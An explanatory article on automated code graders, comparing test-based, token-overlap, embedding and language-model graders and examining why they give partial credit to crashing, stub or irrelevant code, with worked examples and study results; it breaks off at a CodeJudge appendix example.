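# Why automated code graders give partial credit to broken or irrelevant code

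## What do automated code graders measure?

An automated code grader is a program that gives code a score or a verdict without a person reading it. Researchers use graders to compare language models that write code, developers use them to pick the best of several generated solutions, and teachers use them to mark assignments. Some graders only return a verdict of correct or wrong. Others return a number on a scale, which allows partial credit, meaning any score above the minimum and below full marks. Partial credit makes sense for a solution with one small mistake, but graders also give it to code that breaks off halfway, crashes on every input or solves a different problem, where it is harder to justify. Whether such a score is a mistake depends on the grader's purpose, which varies considerably.

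### Four families of grader

*CODEJUDGE* (Tong and Zhang, 2024) groups existing methods into four families by the evidence they use: tests, shared tokens, embeddings, or a language model's reading of the code.

Test-based graders run the code on a set of inputs and compare its outputs with correct outputs written in advance. This measures functional correctness, or whether the code does what the task asks. The usual summary figure is pass@k, the share of tasks for which at least one of k generated solutions passes all the tests. When a solution must pass every test to get credit, code with a missing bracket and code that fails only on one rare case both score zero, though some graders report the fraction of tests passed instead. If there are too few tests, wrong code can pass because it happens to give the right outputs for the inputs tried.

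Token-overlap graders compare the text of the code with a reference solution known to be correct. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts how many short runs of tokens (names, keywords, symbols) the two texts share. It also marks down a candidate shorter than the reference, so one half as long keeps about 37% of its score. *CodeBLEU* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) combines BLEU with three other measures: a token count in which keywords such as `return` weigh five times as much as other tokens, the share of the reference's syntax-tree fragments that reappear in the candidate, and the share of its data-flow links (records of where each variable gets its value) that do. In the paper's worked example, the candidate would not compile because it has a wrong type, an undeclared variable and no closing brace. Its four parts score 75.43, 74.91, 61.90 and 66.67, which average to a CodeBLEU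 score of 69.73 out of 100.

Embedding-based graders also need a reference solution, but they compare lists of numbers that represent each token's meaning in context. *CodeBERTScore* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2023), the best known of them, uses a neural network to encode the candidate and the reference, each together with the task description. After encoding, it drops the task description and all punctuation except arithmetic operators. For every remaining token in the candidate, it finds the most similar token in the reference, then averages these similarities to get precision. It does the same for every remaining token in the reference to get recall, and combines the two into the final score. A missing bracket, which would stop the code from parsing, can therefore affect the score only by changing how the tokens around it are encoded.

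A language-model grader is a language model prompted to score or accept a piece of code, usually by reading it without running it. The prompt contains the task, the code, the criteria and sometimes a reference solution, and the model may also explain its score. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found 42 studies of such graders in software engineering, one from 2023, 15 from 2024 and 26 from 2025 up to August. Of these, 27 dealt with generated code. The method is attractive because it needs neither execution nor a reference solution, and can assess qualities that no test measures, such as readability. It measures whatever the prompt names, to the extent that the model can judge that from the text.

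Tong and Zhang scored several answers to a small Python task, which was to sort the letters inside each word of a sentence and leave the words in place. The table shows the scores from test-based, token-overlap and embedding-based graders.

| Candidate | Tests | BLEU | CodeBLEU | CodeBERTScore (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with a variable renamed | 1 | 0.858 | 0.983 | 0.976 |
| Correct, written with an explicit loop | 1 | 0.231 | 0.851 | 0.800 |
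| Omits the step that joins the sorted letters into a word | 0 | 0.779 | 0.852 | 0.990 |
| Function containing only `pass` | 0 | 0.010 | 0.052 | 0.796 |

The candidate with the missing step stops with a type error on every input because it tries to join lists as if they were strings. All three similarity scores still rank it above the correct loop, though CodeBLEU does so only narrowly. CodeBERTScore puts the empty function within 0.004 of the correct loop. Its values cluster near the top of the range, and Zhou and colleagues hold that the order of the scores matters more than their size, but here the order is also wrong. These scores measure similarity to one known answer rather than correctness, and a program that differs from that answer by a single token may fail to run.

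### Why people grade code without running it

Tests give the most direct evidence of whether code works, but often there are none. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev and Sokolov, 2022) points out that writing tests takes skilled labour and that each new programming language or domain needs its own hand-made set. Some tasks are especially hard to test. Testing a web scraper, for example, requires someone to build and configure stand-ins for the external systems it uses. Tests also need an execution environment, and He and colleagues count setting it up among the main burdens of pass@k. A correct snippet will crash on a machine that lacks the library it imports. Generated code can also do damage when it runs, so evaluators should run it in an isolated sandbox, which makes repeated evaluation cumbersome.

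A different argument for graded scores is that tests cannot separate two failures. Evtikhiev and Sokolov give the task of removing the `None` values from a dictionary `d`, and two answers:

- `print(dict((k,v) for k,v in d.items() if v)))`
- `list(d.values())`

Both fail every test. The top one has an extra closing bracket. Without it, the line would mostly work, though it would remove zeros and empty strings as well as `None`. The other lists all the values, including `None`. A programmer would much rather start from the top one, but a pass rate doesn't distinguish between them. This matters most for small models, which may pass so few tests that their pass rates hardly differ.

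### Usefulness and functional correctness

That preference is about usefulness, meaning how much a snippet would help someone solve the stated problem. To measure it, Evtikhiev and Sokolov asked programmers to rate snippets from 0 to 4. In paraphrase, the levels are:

- **0:** the snippet has nothing to do with the problem and gives no help.
- **1:** something in it bears on the problem, but starting afresh would be easier.
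- **2:** it is worth keeping, though much of it, relative to its length, has to change.
- **3:** a small edit would turn it into a solution.
- **4:** it solves the problem.

The original wording of level 2 describes a snippet that requires "significant changes" but is still useful, and a 2 becomes 50 when the ratings are converted to a 100-point scale. The scale measures how much effort it takes to repair the code compared with writing it from scratch. None of the five descriptions mentions whether the code runs, so a score of 50 does not mean that half the code works. The dictionary answer with the extra bracket could fairly earn a 3 for usefulness and a 0 for functional correctness.

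The two quantities are easy to confuse because both can use the same numbers. *ICE-Score* (Zhuo, 2023) gave a language-model grader two prompts, each with a 0 to 4 scale. The usefulness prompt closely follows the wording above. In the correctness prompt, 0 means failing all possible tests and 4 means passing them all.

### Four kinds of defective code

Most of the disputed scores are for four kinds of code. In each example below, the request is to print or return the largest number in a list `xs`.

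| Kind | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed code | Code that the language's parser rejects | `print(max(xs)` |
| Non-running code | Code that cannot start, or stops with an error before giving a result | `print(maximum(xs))` |
| Stub | A function with a name and arguments but no working body | `def largest(xs): pass` |
| Irrelevant code | Valid code that does something other than what the task asks | `print(len(xs))` |

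Malformed code is always non-running too, because Python parses a whole file before executing any of it. But some non-running code is grammatical, such as `print(maximum(xs))`, which fails only because Python has no built-in function called `maximum`. Stubs and irrelevant code run without errors, so a check that the code executes will pass both.

In compiled languages such as C++ or Rust, the compiler rejects much more than the parser does, including undeclared variables and values of the wrong type. Code that fails to compile can't run, but much of it has valid syntax.

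### Counting a grader's mistakes

A grader that labels code "correct" or "wrong" can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance labels wrong code "correct", and a false rejection labels correct code "wrong". Suppose a grader sees 40 wrong snippets and 60 correct ones, accepts 10 of the wrong ones and rejects 6 of the correct ones. Its false acceptance rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%, and its false rejection rate is 6 out of 60, or 10%. Its overall accuracy is 84%, but that figure combines both kinds of error and so doesn't show how often the grader accepts wrong code.

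Graded scores need a cut-off before anyone can count errors this way. If 3 out of 4 is the pass mark, a stub with a score of 2 is no false acceptance, although the credit is still undeserved. Many studies therefore report a rank correlation, which measures how far two sets of scores put the same items in the same order. Kendall's tau does this by comparing pairs. Say human raters give four snippets 4, 3, 1 and 0, and a grader gives the same four 4, 2, 3 and 1. There are six pairs. The grader agrees with the humans on the order of five and reverses one, the two middle snippets, so

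tau = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67.

A tau of 1 means full agreement, and −1 means a complete reversal. Spearman's rho, the other common measure, is calculated from the ranks themselves and is 0.8 here. Tau needs a correction when scores tie, as they often do on a five-point scale.

A grader can give every bad answer too much partial credit without lowering its rank correlation, as long as it keeps the answers in order. If the grader had given 4, 3, 2 and 1, tau would be exactly 1, even though the worthless last snippet received a point.

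Zhou and colleagues report a Kendall's tau of 0.517 between CodeBERTScore and human usefulness ratings of short Python snippets, compared with 0.374 for BLEU. If there were no ties, 0.517 would mean that CodeBERTScore ordered about three in four pairs of snippets the same way the human ratings did.

### How often generated code fails to run

Code that doesn't run is still common enough in 2026 to matter, at least from small and mid-sized models. In the larger analysis of error types, *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) examined solutions by seven models to 1,651 programming-contest problems in C++, Java, C and Rust. It collected 52,669 programs that failed to compile and 34,057 that compiled but hit a runtime error. Rust, which has strict compile-time checks, accounts for 23,416 of the compile failures, compared with 6,996 for Java.

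Seven models each wrote five solutions per problem in each of four languages and two prompting styles, which makes about 462,000 programs. By these counts, roughly 11% of the programs did not compile and another 7% failed while running.

The models differ widely in how many compile errors they produce. The table gives the counts for C++ under the plain prompt, for which each model wrote about 8,250 programs. One program can contain several errors, so the counts are an upper limit on the number of failed programs.

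| Model | Compile errors | Missing import | Incompatible types |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss:120b | 102 | 1.0% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 347 | 57.1% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 571 | 93.2% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 970 | 55.9% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 1,019 | 56.0% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 1,211 | 51.2% | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2,486 | 53.5% | 22.9% |

At most 1.2% of the programs by gpt-oss:120b failed to compile, compared with up to 30% of those by Qwen2.5 14B. A language model labeled the error types, and its labels exactly matched human labels on 84 to 91% of a hand-checked sample, depending on the language. The classification has no separate category for errors such as missing brackets, so it does not show how much of this code was malformed.

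Programs with a trivial compile error often have other faults too. Nogueira and colleagues looked at what models did after receiving the error message for a missing import, the most common C++ fault, which one added line should fix. Only 12.4% of these programs went on to pass all tests. In 68.0%, the import error went away but the program still failed. Code that gets partial credit because it looks one line short of working may therefore be much further from correct.

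*Beyond Pass Rate* (Arefin, 2026) reports a far higher failure rate. Nine openly available models attempted 2,707 problems from the practice site LeetCode in 12 languages, and the site's own judge ran the results. The judge accepted 38,761 of 325,343 attempts. Compile errors made up 63.25% of the rest and were the leading cause of failure for every model, so more than half of all attempts did not compile. But these models had 3 to 27 billion parameters and were all from 2024, and the best had a mean correctness of 23.64%.

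Neither study includes a leading model of late 2026. The gap between gpt-oss:120b and the smaller models suggests that compile failures become rare as models improve, so a grader will receive far more code that doesn't run from small models than from the strongest ones.

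## What does undeserved credit look like on a single snippet?

ICE-Score, the grader that Zhuo built in 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, is about as simple as a language-model grader can be, so its mistakes are easy to see. It takes one prompt and returns a score from 0 to 4. The prompt contains the task, the code, the five levels of either the usefulness or the correctness scale, and three steps: work out what the task requires, compare the code with that, and assign a score. It can also include a reference solution. The method comes from G-EVAL, a grader for ordinary prose. G-EVAL has a model write the evaluation steps, then takes a weighted average of repeated scores. ICE-Score uses fixed steps and runs the model at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable next token, so each snippet needs only one query.

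ICE-Score never parses or runs the code. Zhuo notes that generated code is often badly formatted and needs cleaning up before it can be compiled, but ICE-Score skips that step. Earlier work had found that language models handle messy input well, and Zhuo hypothesizes that they can also understand code without proper formatting. That is a stronger assumption for Python than for most languages, because Python code that has lost its indentation may not parse. In the usage example in ICE-Score's repository, the grader scores four lines that add up a list and end in `return sum`, with no function around them. Python rejects a `return` outside a function, so the lines can't run as written, though they would work as a function body.

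### How well its scores match human ratings

Zhuo tested the grader on snippets from *Out of the BLEU*, which Evtikhiev and colleagues had asked programmers to rate for usefulness. The snippets are five code generators' answers to 472 short Python tasks from CoNaLa, a collection of questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. For each task, Zhuo calculated Kendall's tau between each metric's scores and the human ratings of the five answers, then averaged over the tasks. ICE-Score reached 0.556, compared with 0.505 for the best earlier metric, a variant of CodeBERTScore. If there were no ties, ICE-Score would have put about 78% of pairs in the same order as the human ratings, compared with 75% for the CodeBERTScore variant.

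The correctness prompt also ranked first in its own test, which used translations of HumanEval, a set of small programming tasks. Its average tau with test results across four languages was 0.336, compared with 0.253 for CodeBLEU, the best earlier metric.

ICE-Score lost its lead on usefulness when Tong and Zhang repeated the CoNaLa experiment with a later version of GPT-3.5. Its tau fell to 0.462, below CodeBERTScore's 0.499, and to 0.253 when the prompt included a reference solution. Tong and Zhang's tau for BLEU, 0.437, nearly matches Zhuo's 0.439, so the change probably comes from the language model rather than the data. With the larger Llama-3-70B as the grader, tau without a reference was 0.603.

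### A crashing answer and a stub

An average over hundreds of tasks does not show which code gets too much credit. For that, the letter-sorting task from Tong and Zhang is more useful. A correct answer turns "hi you" into "hi ouy". One wrong answer is the stub containing only `pass`. The other returns this expression:

`' '.join([sorted(list(i)) for i in s.split(' ')])`

For "hi you", the list comprehension produces the lists `['h', 'i']` and `['o', 'u', 'y']`, but `join` accepts only strings, so Python raises a `TypeError`. The correct version wraps `sorted(list(i))` in an inner `''.join(...)`, which turns each list into a string.

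The function fails on every string, including the empty one. `''.split(' ')` returns a list holding one empty string, `sorted` turns that string into an empty list, and `join` fails when it reaches that list. With `s.split()` instead, the empty string would have worked.

BLEU gave the crashing answer 0.779 and a correct solution written with an explicit loop 0.231. The table shows how other graders scored the same answers. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of tokens that the candidate and the reference share in the same order. chrF compares short runs of characters, and METEOR matches single tokens and accounts for their order. RUBY compares graphs of how the parts of each program depend on one another, or compares syntax trees or plain text when it can't build the graphs. CodeJudge is Tong and Zhang's own language-model grader, which either gives a verdict of 0 or 1 or lists the errors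 it finds and deducts marks for each. It gave these answers the same scores with and without a reference.

| Grader | Stub | Crashing answer | Correct, explicit loop | Correct, variable renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.267 | 0.914 | 0.431 | 0.947 |
| chrF | 0.266 | 0.852 | 0.466 | 0.891 |
| METEOR | 0.164 | 0.846 | 0.705 | 0.947 |
| RUBY | 0.364 | 0.811 | 0.533 | 0.990 |
| ICE-Score, no reference (0 to 4) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
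| ICE-Score, with reference (0 to 4) | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| CodeJudge, verdict | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| CodeJudge, graded (0 to 1) | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without a reference, ICE-Score gave the stub 2.0, the same score as the crashing answer. Neither scale supports a 2.0, because the stub fails every test, which makes its correctness 0, and has nothing in it to keep and repair, which makes its usefulness 0, or 1 at most. All four overlap measures in the table rank the stub last, as does ICE-Score when it has the reference.

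The reference created a different problem by raising the crashing answer's score to 3.0, the same as the correct loop's. A 3 is fair for the crashing answer if the scale measures usefulness, because one extra call fixes it, but its correctness score should be 0. The loop deserves a 4 on both scales, since it solves the task and needs no changes. So if the scores measure usefulness, the two answers tied because the working code got too little credit.

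The consequences depend on the pass mark. Tong and Zhang count code as correct only if ICE-Score rates it 4. Under that rule, ICE-Score accepts no incorrect code here, but without a reference it rejects both correct answers. With a pass mark of 3, it would accept both, but when given a reference it would also accept the code that always crashes.

CodeJudge distinguishes correct from incorrect code in all four cases, as expected in an example its developers chose to introduce it. Its graded score still gives half marks to a function that never returns, because CodeJudge deducts half the marks for one logic error. Tong and Zhang call this answer "partially correct" and the stub "completely useless", so they intended the half marks.

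### A constructed example: flattening a list

The crashing answer in the letter-sorting task is at least close to a solution. Undeserved credit is harder to spot when code looks close to a solution but isn't. In an invented example, the task is to flatten a list of lists called `lst`, so that `[[1, 2], [3]]` becomes `[1, 2, 3]`. A correct answer is `[x for sub in lst for x in sub]`. The table lists three wrong answers.

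| Answer | What it does | Usefulness one could argue for |
|---|---|---|
| `[x for x in lst]` | Runs, and returns a copy of the list with the inner lists intact | 1 or 2 |
| `[x for x in lst` | Does not parse | 1 or 2, but no more than the complete version |
| `def flatten(lst): pass` | Runs, and returns `None` | 0 or 1 |

`[x for x in lst]` could get a 2 because a list comprehension is the right tool and most of the line survives the repair. It could also get a 1, because the repair adds four tokens and changes one in an answer of only seven, and anyone who knows how to make that repair could type the whole line just as quickly. A 3 would be right only if those changes were slight, and a 4 would be wrong.

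The answer scores close to zero on functional correctness. It handles only the empty list correctly, because copying an empty list gives the same result as flattening it. A grader that awards the fraction of tests passed would give it some credit if the tests include the empty list. The stub would get no credit even then, because it returns `None` instead of an empty list.

A language-model grader could mistake the single loop in this answer for the familiar double one. If the prompt includes the correct answer, the similarity between the two lines could also mislead the grader. Every token of `[x for x in lst]` appears in the correct line, and so do five of its six pairs of neighboring tokens. Overlap measures such as BLEU reward this similarity directly. Evtikhiev and colleagues give a real example in which the task was to concatenate the strings in `['a', 'b', 'c']`. One model's answer,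 `set(['a','b','b'])`, got a BLEU score of 48.09 out of 100, even though it concatenates nothing and has the wrong letters.

The version without its closing bracket has a syntax error, but the more important fault is that it doesn't flatten anything, even when adding the bracket makes the line run. A grader that describes the answer as one character short of a solution and awards a 3 has identified the syntax error but missed the more important fault. A parser would reject this answer and accept the other two, although all three fail the task.

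The grader might give the stub undue credit for its name. `flatten(lst)` restates the request, so one could call it relevant information and award a 1. A 2 requires something worth keeping, and the stub doesn't attempt a solution.

### Real answers that miss the question

The appendix to the ICE-Score paper has a real list comprehension with the same fault. The task was to check whether all elements of a list `myList` are identical, and one generated answer was `[i for i in myList if i == i]` (spacing tidied).

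This code keeps every element that equals itself. Nearly every Python value does, with exceptions such as the floating-point value NaN ("not a number"), so the result is normally a copy of the list. The code never compares one element with another. It also returns a list instead of `True` or `False`. Python treats any non-empty list as true, so in an `if` statement this expression would nearly always indicate that the elements are identical. The human grade was 1. GPT-3.5 gave it a 3, with or without the reference solution. When Zhuo asked for step-by-step reasoning, the score fell to 1 without the reference and rose to 4 with it. In the reasoning behind the 4, the model correctly described the filter and then added, "This essentially checks if all elements in 'myList' are identical."

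The table shows this answer and five others from the same appendix, with the usefulness scores from all four versions of the prompt.

| Task | Answer | Human | No reference | With reference | Step by step, no reference | Step by step, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are all elements identical? | `[i for i in myList if i == i]` | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Same | `[int(i) for i in range(100)]` | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
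| Same | `[i for i in myList if i == 2]` | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Put 20 spaces between strings | `'Python : Very Good'.ljust(20)` | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Convert a string from CP-1251 to UTF-8 | `import codecs` | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Same | `unicodedata.normalize('NFKD', string).encode('utf8')` | 0 or 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The largest gap is on the spacing task. The request was to set the number of spaces between "Python", ":" and "Very Good" to 20. The snippet calls `ljust(20)`, which pads a string on the right until it is 20 characters long. This string already has 18, so the call adds two spaces at the end and changes nothing between the words. GPT-3.5 gave the code full marks in three of the four versions, even though it matches the request only in using the number 20 and a function that adds spaces.

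`import codecs` loads a standard Python module for converting between text encodings and does nothing with it. The line with `unicodedata.normalize` produces UTF-8 but doesn't decode the CP-1251 text, which the task also requires.

The appendix prints 15 answers to these three tasks, and 11 of them have a human grade of 0. When asked for only a number, GPT-3.5 scored nine of the 11 above 0, with or without the reference. Without the reference, five of the nine got a 1, but three got a 3 or a 4. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the number with undeserved credit to five, and adding the reference reduced it to two, both of which got a 4. Eleven snippets are too few to establish a rate, but the credit for this worthless code ranged from one point to full marks.

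### Errors in the human grades

Some of the disagreements in the table come from questionable human grades. `[i for i in myList if i == 2]` picks out the elements equal to 2, which has little to do with whether all elements are the same. The human grade was 3, but GPT-3.5's grade of 1 is easier to defend. The `unicodedata.normalize` line appears twice in the appendix, as the output of two different code generators, and its human grade is 1 in one place and 0 in the other.

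The raters were also sometimes too strict. Zhuo found that the reference solutions averaged only 3.4 out of 4. For a task about sending a signal to the current process, one answer matches the reference exactly but received a human grade of 3. Another answer to the same task, `sys.signal('signal.SIGUSR1')`, received a 4, although Python's `sys` module has no `signal` function, so the line raises an error.

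Evtikhiev and colleagues collected about 4.5 grades per snippet on this dataset. According to earlier machine translation research they cite, a stable score for a single item takes at least 15, so they used the ratings to compare whole models and did not analyze individual snippets. The tau of 0.556 measures agreement with these ratings one task at a time, so it reflects both noise in the human grades and the automated grader's mistakes.

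## When does code that does not run deserve partial credit?

A program that crashes on every input may be one bracket away from working, and people who evaluate code disagree about whether such a program deserves partial credit. Some would give it none, because users need code that works. Others argue that broken code can still save a developer time, so its score should reflect how close it is to correct.

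Survey evidence supports the strict position. In *A Large-Scale Survey on the Usability of AI Programming Assistants*, Liang, Yang and Myers (2023) asked developers why they give up on generated code. The most common reasons were that it does the wrong thing or fails to meet their requirements. Small errors also matter more in code than in prose. A reader can follow a paragraph with a typo, but Python won't execute any part of a file with an unclosed bracket. When another program uses the code automatically, nobody is there to add the bracket, so the nearly correct file is worth no more than an empty one.

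Tong and Zhang defend partial credit because models often produce code that skips one step or mishandles a rare input, and many developers would rather change a few lines than start from scratch. They cite two studies of programmers using GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the user types.

### What developers do with faulty suggestions

In *Expectation vs. Experience*, Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022) observed 24 people, all but one of them students, working on two Python tasks. They used Copilot for one and ordinary autocomplete for the other, and had 20 minutes for each. Nineteen preferred Copilot, often because it gave them somewhere to start. One participant said that even incorrect code "can point me in the right direction".

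When the suggested code contained an error, 12 participants tried to repair it, though five of them would only if the code was easy to read. Seven said they would rewrite everything instead. The participant who praised incorrect code for its direction also threw away a whole generated function because it was too hard to debug.

Participants failed to finish five tasks with Copilot and two without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Incorrect suggestions caused three of the five failures. In one of these, Copilot proposed a regular expression for extracting links from a web page. The participant spent the full 20 minutes trying to fix it and overlooked an easier method, parsing the page's HTML. Vaithilingam and colleagues observed that participants recognized such errors but underestimated the work of fixing them. A usefulness scale that starts at 0 cannot show that code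 left its user worse off than an empty file would have.

The other study, *Grounded Copilot* (Barke, James and Polikarpova, 2022), followed 20 programmers and found that their tolerance for errors depended on what they were doing. When they already knew what to write, they quickly dismissed most suggestions that didn't match it, and accepted an almost-correct one only if the fix was obvious. One programmer accepted a call to `handshake()`, found that no such function existed, and changed the name to `do_dh_handshake()` without losing focus. The suggestion would have crashed unedited, but it still saved some typing.

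Programmers who were unsure how to proceed accepted much rougher code. One took a 40-line block because it was close enough to modify. Another accepted 15 lines of Rust, kept the `match` statement that chose between cases, and deleted the contents of every branch. But a third never finished the task. The suggested code opened a file as read-only, so writing to it failed. The programmer didn't find the cause and spent a long time adding code to solve an unrelated problem.

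Both studies support Tong and Zhang's claim that broken code can be a good starting point, but its value depended on whether the programmer could find the fault. The number of characters that need changing is a poor guide to that. The read-only file needed only a small correction, but its user couldn't fix it.

### How programmers rate code that fails its tests

Neither study quantified the value of each faulty suggestion. Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, asked 49 professional programmers to rate answers that five models had written to HumanEval tasks. Participants saw each answer beside a correct solution and rated, from 1 to 5, how useful the answer would be as a starting point and how much effort it would take to fix.

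Of the 290 answers analyzed, 77 passed their tests, and 75 of those had a usefulness rating of at least 3, or "somewhat useful". Of the 213 that failed, 90 (42%) were also rated at least 3. Usefulness had a correlation of 0.94 with estimated repair effort and 0.87 with perceived correctness.

The 42% is probably too high for ordinary model output. Dibia and colleagues chose many tasks on which the test result and the similarity to the reference solution disagreed, which added failed answers that looked nearly right. Raters could also see the correct solution on the screen, which made faults easier to find than in real work. Their effort ratings were estimates, and participants in the Vaithilingam study made inaccurate estimates. The figure also covers all code that failed its tests, whether it crashed or ran and gave a wrong result.

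To give partial credit automatically, Dibia and colleagues propose the score

min(1, P + S),

where P is 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't, and S is its textual similarity to the reference solution. S equals 1 minus the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. The combined score had a correlation of 0.70 with the usefulness ratings, compared with about 0.61 for the test result alone.

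In the list-flattening example, this formula gives credit to code that flattens nothing. Turning `[x for x in lst]` into the 31-character correct answer takes 16 edits, so it scores 1 − 16/31, or about 0.48. The stub `def flatten(lst): pass` scores at least 0.10 because it shares the name `lst` with the reference. In the Microsoft study, failed answers that closely resembled the reference received usefulness ratings across the whole scale, so resemblance does little to identify useful failures. Dibia and colleagues recommend using the combined score to choose which model to deploy, and separate test and similarity scores to diagnose a model's faults.

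The CodeBERTScore, ICE-Score and CodeJudge papers all compare their graders with a different set of usefulness ratings, from *Out of the BLEU*. Evtikhiev and colleagues collected these from 16 computer science researchers, three of whom had less than two years' experience with Python. The researchers also rated the reference solutions, without knowing which snippets they were. Zhuo found that those solutions averaged 3.4 out of 4, so a broken snippet that deserves a 3 is only 0.4 points below the average for code that is supposed to be correct.

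Evtikhiev and colleagues published average ratings, but not how closely the programmers who rated the code agreed or how they scored snippets that don't run. Other researchers could work out both from the individual ratings, which were also released. In the Microsoft study, where most answers had two ratings, the raters agreed exactly in 50% of cases and came within one point in 75%. A one-point difference between a grader and a single person is therefore weak evidence that the grader is wrong.

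### What exam readers excuse

Exam boards have to answer the same question about students' code, and some publish their rules. The College Board's *AP® Computer Science A 2024 Scoring Guidelines* (2024) apply to a Java exam for American high-school students. That year, 494 readers scored the work of 98,136 students, according to Blaheta's *Chief Reader Report on Student Responses* (2024).

The guidelines list errors for which students lose no points, including missing braces where the indentation makes the intention clear and missing parentheses around the condition of an `if` or `while`. Java code without those parentheses does not compile, but it can still earn full marks.

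Readers also excuse a misspelled name that keeps code from compiling, such as "ArayList" for "ArrayList", if the context leaves no doubt about the intended name. The guidelines give a counterexample in which a student declares two variables, `G=99` and `g=0`, and then writes `while (G < 10)` instead of `while (g < 10)`. The reader may not assume that the student meant the lower-case variable. The line compiles, but the loop never starts, because 99 is not less than 10. Whether code compiles therefore doesn't settle whether the rules penalize it.

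Educative's *Scoring Guidelines*, a summary of the exam's rules, says that readers first apply the question's scoring criteria. They can then deduct penalty points, but only in a part of the question that has already earned credit. So a method that meets none of the criteria gets zero, even if its syntax is clean.

These rules suit an exam, which measures what a student knows about programming. A student who understands loops can easily leave out a parenthesis, but may be much less likely to use the wrong variable. A developer who needs a working program has less reason to be lenient, although the requirement that the correction be obvious resembles what Barke and colleagues saw programmers do.

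### Do language models value the same things as developers?

If a score should reflect what developers find useful, it has to roughly match their judgment. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, used a framework called TRACE to test how well automated judges do this. They collected about 500 cases in each of three settings: code completion, programming by chat, and edits requested in natural language. In each case, a developer had chosen between two answers. Thirteen judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, then had to predict the developer's choice. Random guessing would be right half the time.

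The table shows the best judge in each setting, counting only pairs on which the judge picked the same answer when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. Other people also judged 30 pairs per setting, and the last column gives the share on which their majority agreed with the original developer.

| Setting | Best judge | Agreement with the developer | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
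| Completion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% | 83.3% |
| Chat | Atla Selene 1 (70B) | 67.4% | 70.0% |
| Requested edits | Skywork Critic (70B) | 56.1% | 66.7% |

The best judges therefore beat chance by only 6 to 18 percentage points. These figures also leave out the unstable verdicts, which makes the judges look more accurate than they are. Over all completion pairs, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy was 55.6%. But people also found the task hard, especially for edits, though the human figures are rough because they come from only 30 pairs. Some of the shortfall reflects differences in taste between developers, which no judge could predict from the code.

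To find out what developers and judges weighted differently, Mittal and colleagues listed criteria for each setting and had a language model mark which answer in each pair did better on each criterion. They then fitted one statistical model to the developers' choices and one to each judge's, and compared the weights.

For completions, the judges gave more weight than developers did to "functional and logical alignment" and less to explicit, clear code. One task was to count, for each day, the consecutive previous days on which a stock's price was no higher than on that day. The developer chose the completion that explicitly wrote out the first day's value, but five of the eight judges with stable verdicts preferred the more compact completion that omitted it. The judges also gave clarity too little weight for edits. In chat, they overvalued explanations of the code and undervalued detail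 specific to the user's problem.

TRACE shows that a language model's opinion is weak evidence of what a particular developer would find useful, at least for judges from 2025 and earlier. It doesn't show that developers care less than judges about whether code works. The model that marked the criteria didn't run the code, and in the stock example it marked the developer's choice down on "functional alignment" for handling the first day separately. TRACE also doesn't report results for broken code on its own.

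### A test for undeserved credit

Whether partial credit is an error depends on what the score is supposed to measure. If it is supposed to measure functional correctness, code that never produces a result should get the minimum, even if the fix is trivial. If it is supposed to measure usefulness, the score should depend on how much of a solution the repaired code would provide and whether finishing it would be easier than starting again.

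A practical way to decide is to make the obvious repair and judge the result. With its closing bracket restored, `print(max(xs)` prints the largest number, so it deserves a high usefulness score. After the same repair, `[x for x in lst` still returns a nested list, so the missing bracket was not its main problem. Many real failures are like the second example, including most of the C++ programs with a missing import that Nogueira and colleagues examined.

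The table applies the test to the four examples from the start, where the task was to print or return the largest number in `xs`.

| Code | Functional correctness (0 to 4) | Usefulness (0 to 4) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `print(max(xs)` | 0 | 3 | Adding a bracket gives a correct solution |
| `print(maximum(xs))` | 0 | 3 | Correcting one name gives a correct solution |
| `def largest(xs): pass` | 0 | 0, or 1 at most | It contains no attempt at a solution |
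| `print(len(xs))` | 0 | 0, or 1 at most | It computes a different quantity |

The last example is harder to grade than it looks, because changing `len` to `max` would also fix it. But the whole task was to find the largest number, and `len` doesn't do that. The rest of the answer is a `print` call around the name of the list, which saves the user almost nothing. The code could also pass a badly chosen test by accident, since the list `[1, 2, 3]` has a length of 3 and a largest value of 3.

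One of Barke's programmers kept a `match` statement that already divided the problem into cases, but a stub that only restates the request has no such structure. Even a usefulness score of 1 would not mean that the stub saves any work, because that score is for snippets that are harder to fix than to replace. Giving `print(max(xs)` 2 out of 4 is too high if the score measures correctness and slightly too low if it measures usefulness. A 2 for a stub or for irrelevant code is too high on both scales.

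## Why do language models misread broken or irrelevant code as useful?

When a grader gives a stub 2 out of 4, the score alone doesn't show why. The model may have filled in the missing code and graded the result, misread what the code does, lacked information about the surrounding project, or reacted to names and comments. The grader's explanation can show where its reasoning failed on one snippet, but not always why. Stronger evidence comes from experiments that change one feature of the code without changing its behavior, then check whether the verdict changes. Most of those experiments used complete programs that run, so they are weaker evidence about stubs and malformed code.

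### Grading a repaired version of the code

The clearest example of a repair that misled a grader is in the appendix to the CodeJudge paper. The task was to find the vowel closest to the right-hand end of a word that stands between two consonants. For "yogurt", the answer is "u". The submitted code was a stub:

```
def get_closest_vowel(word):
    pass
```

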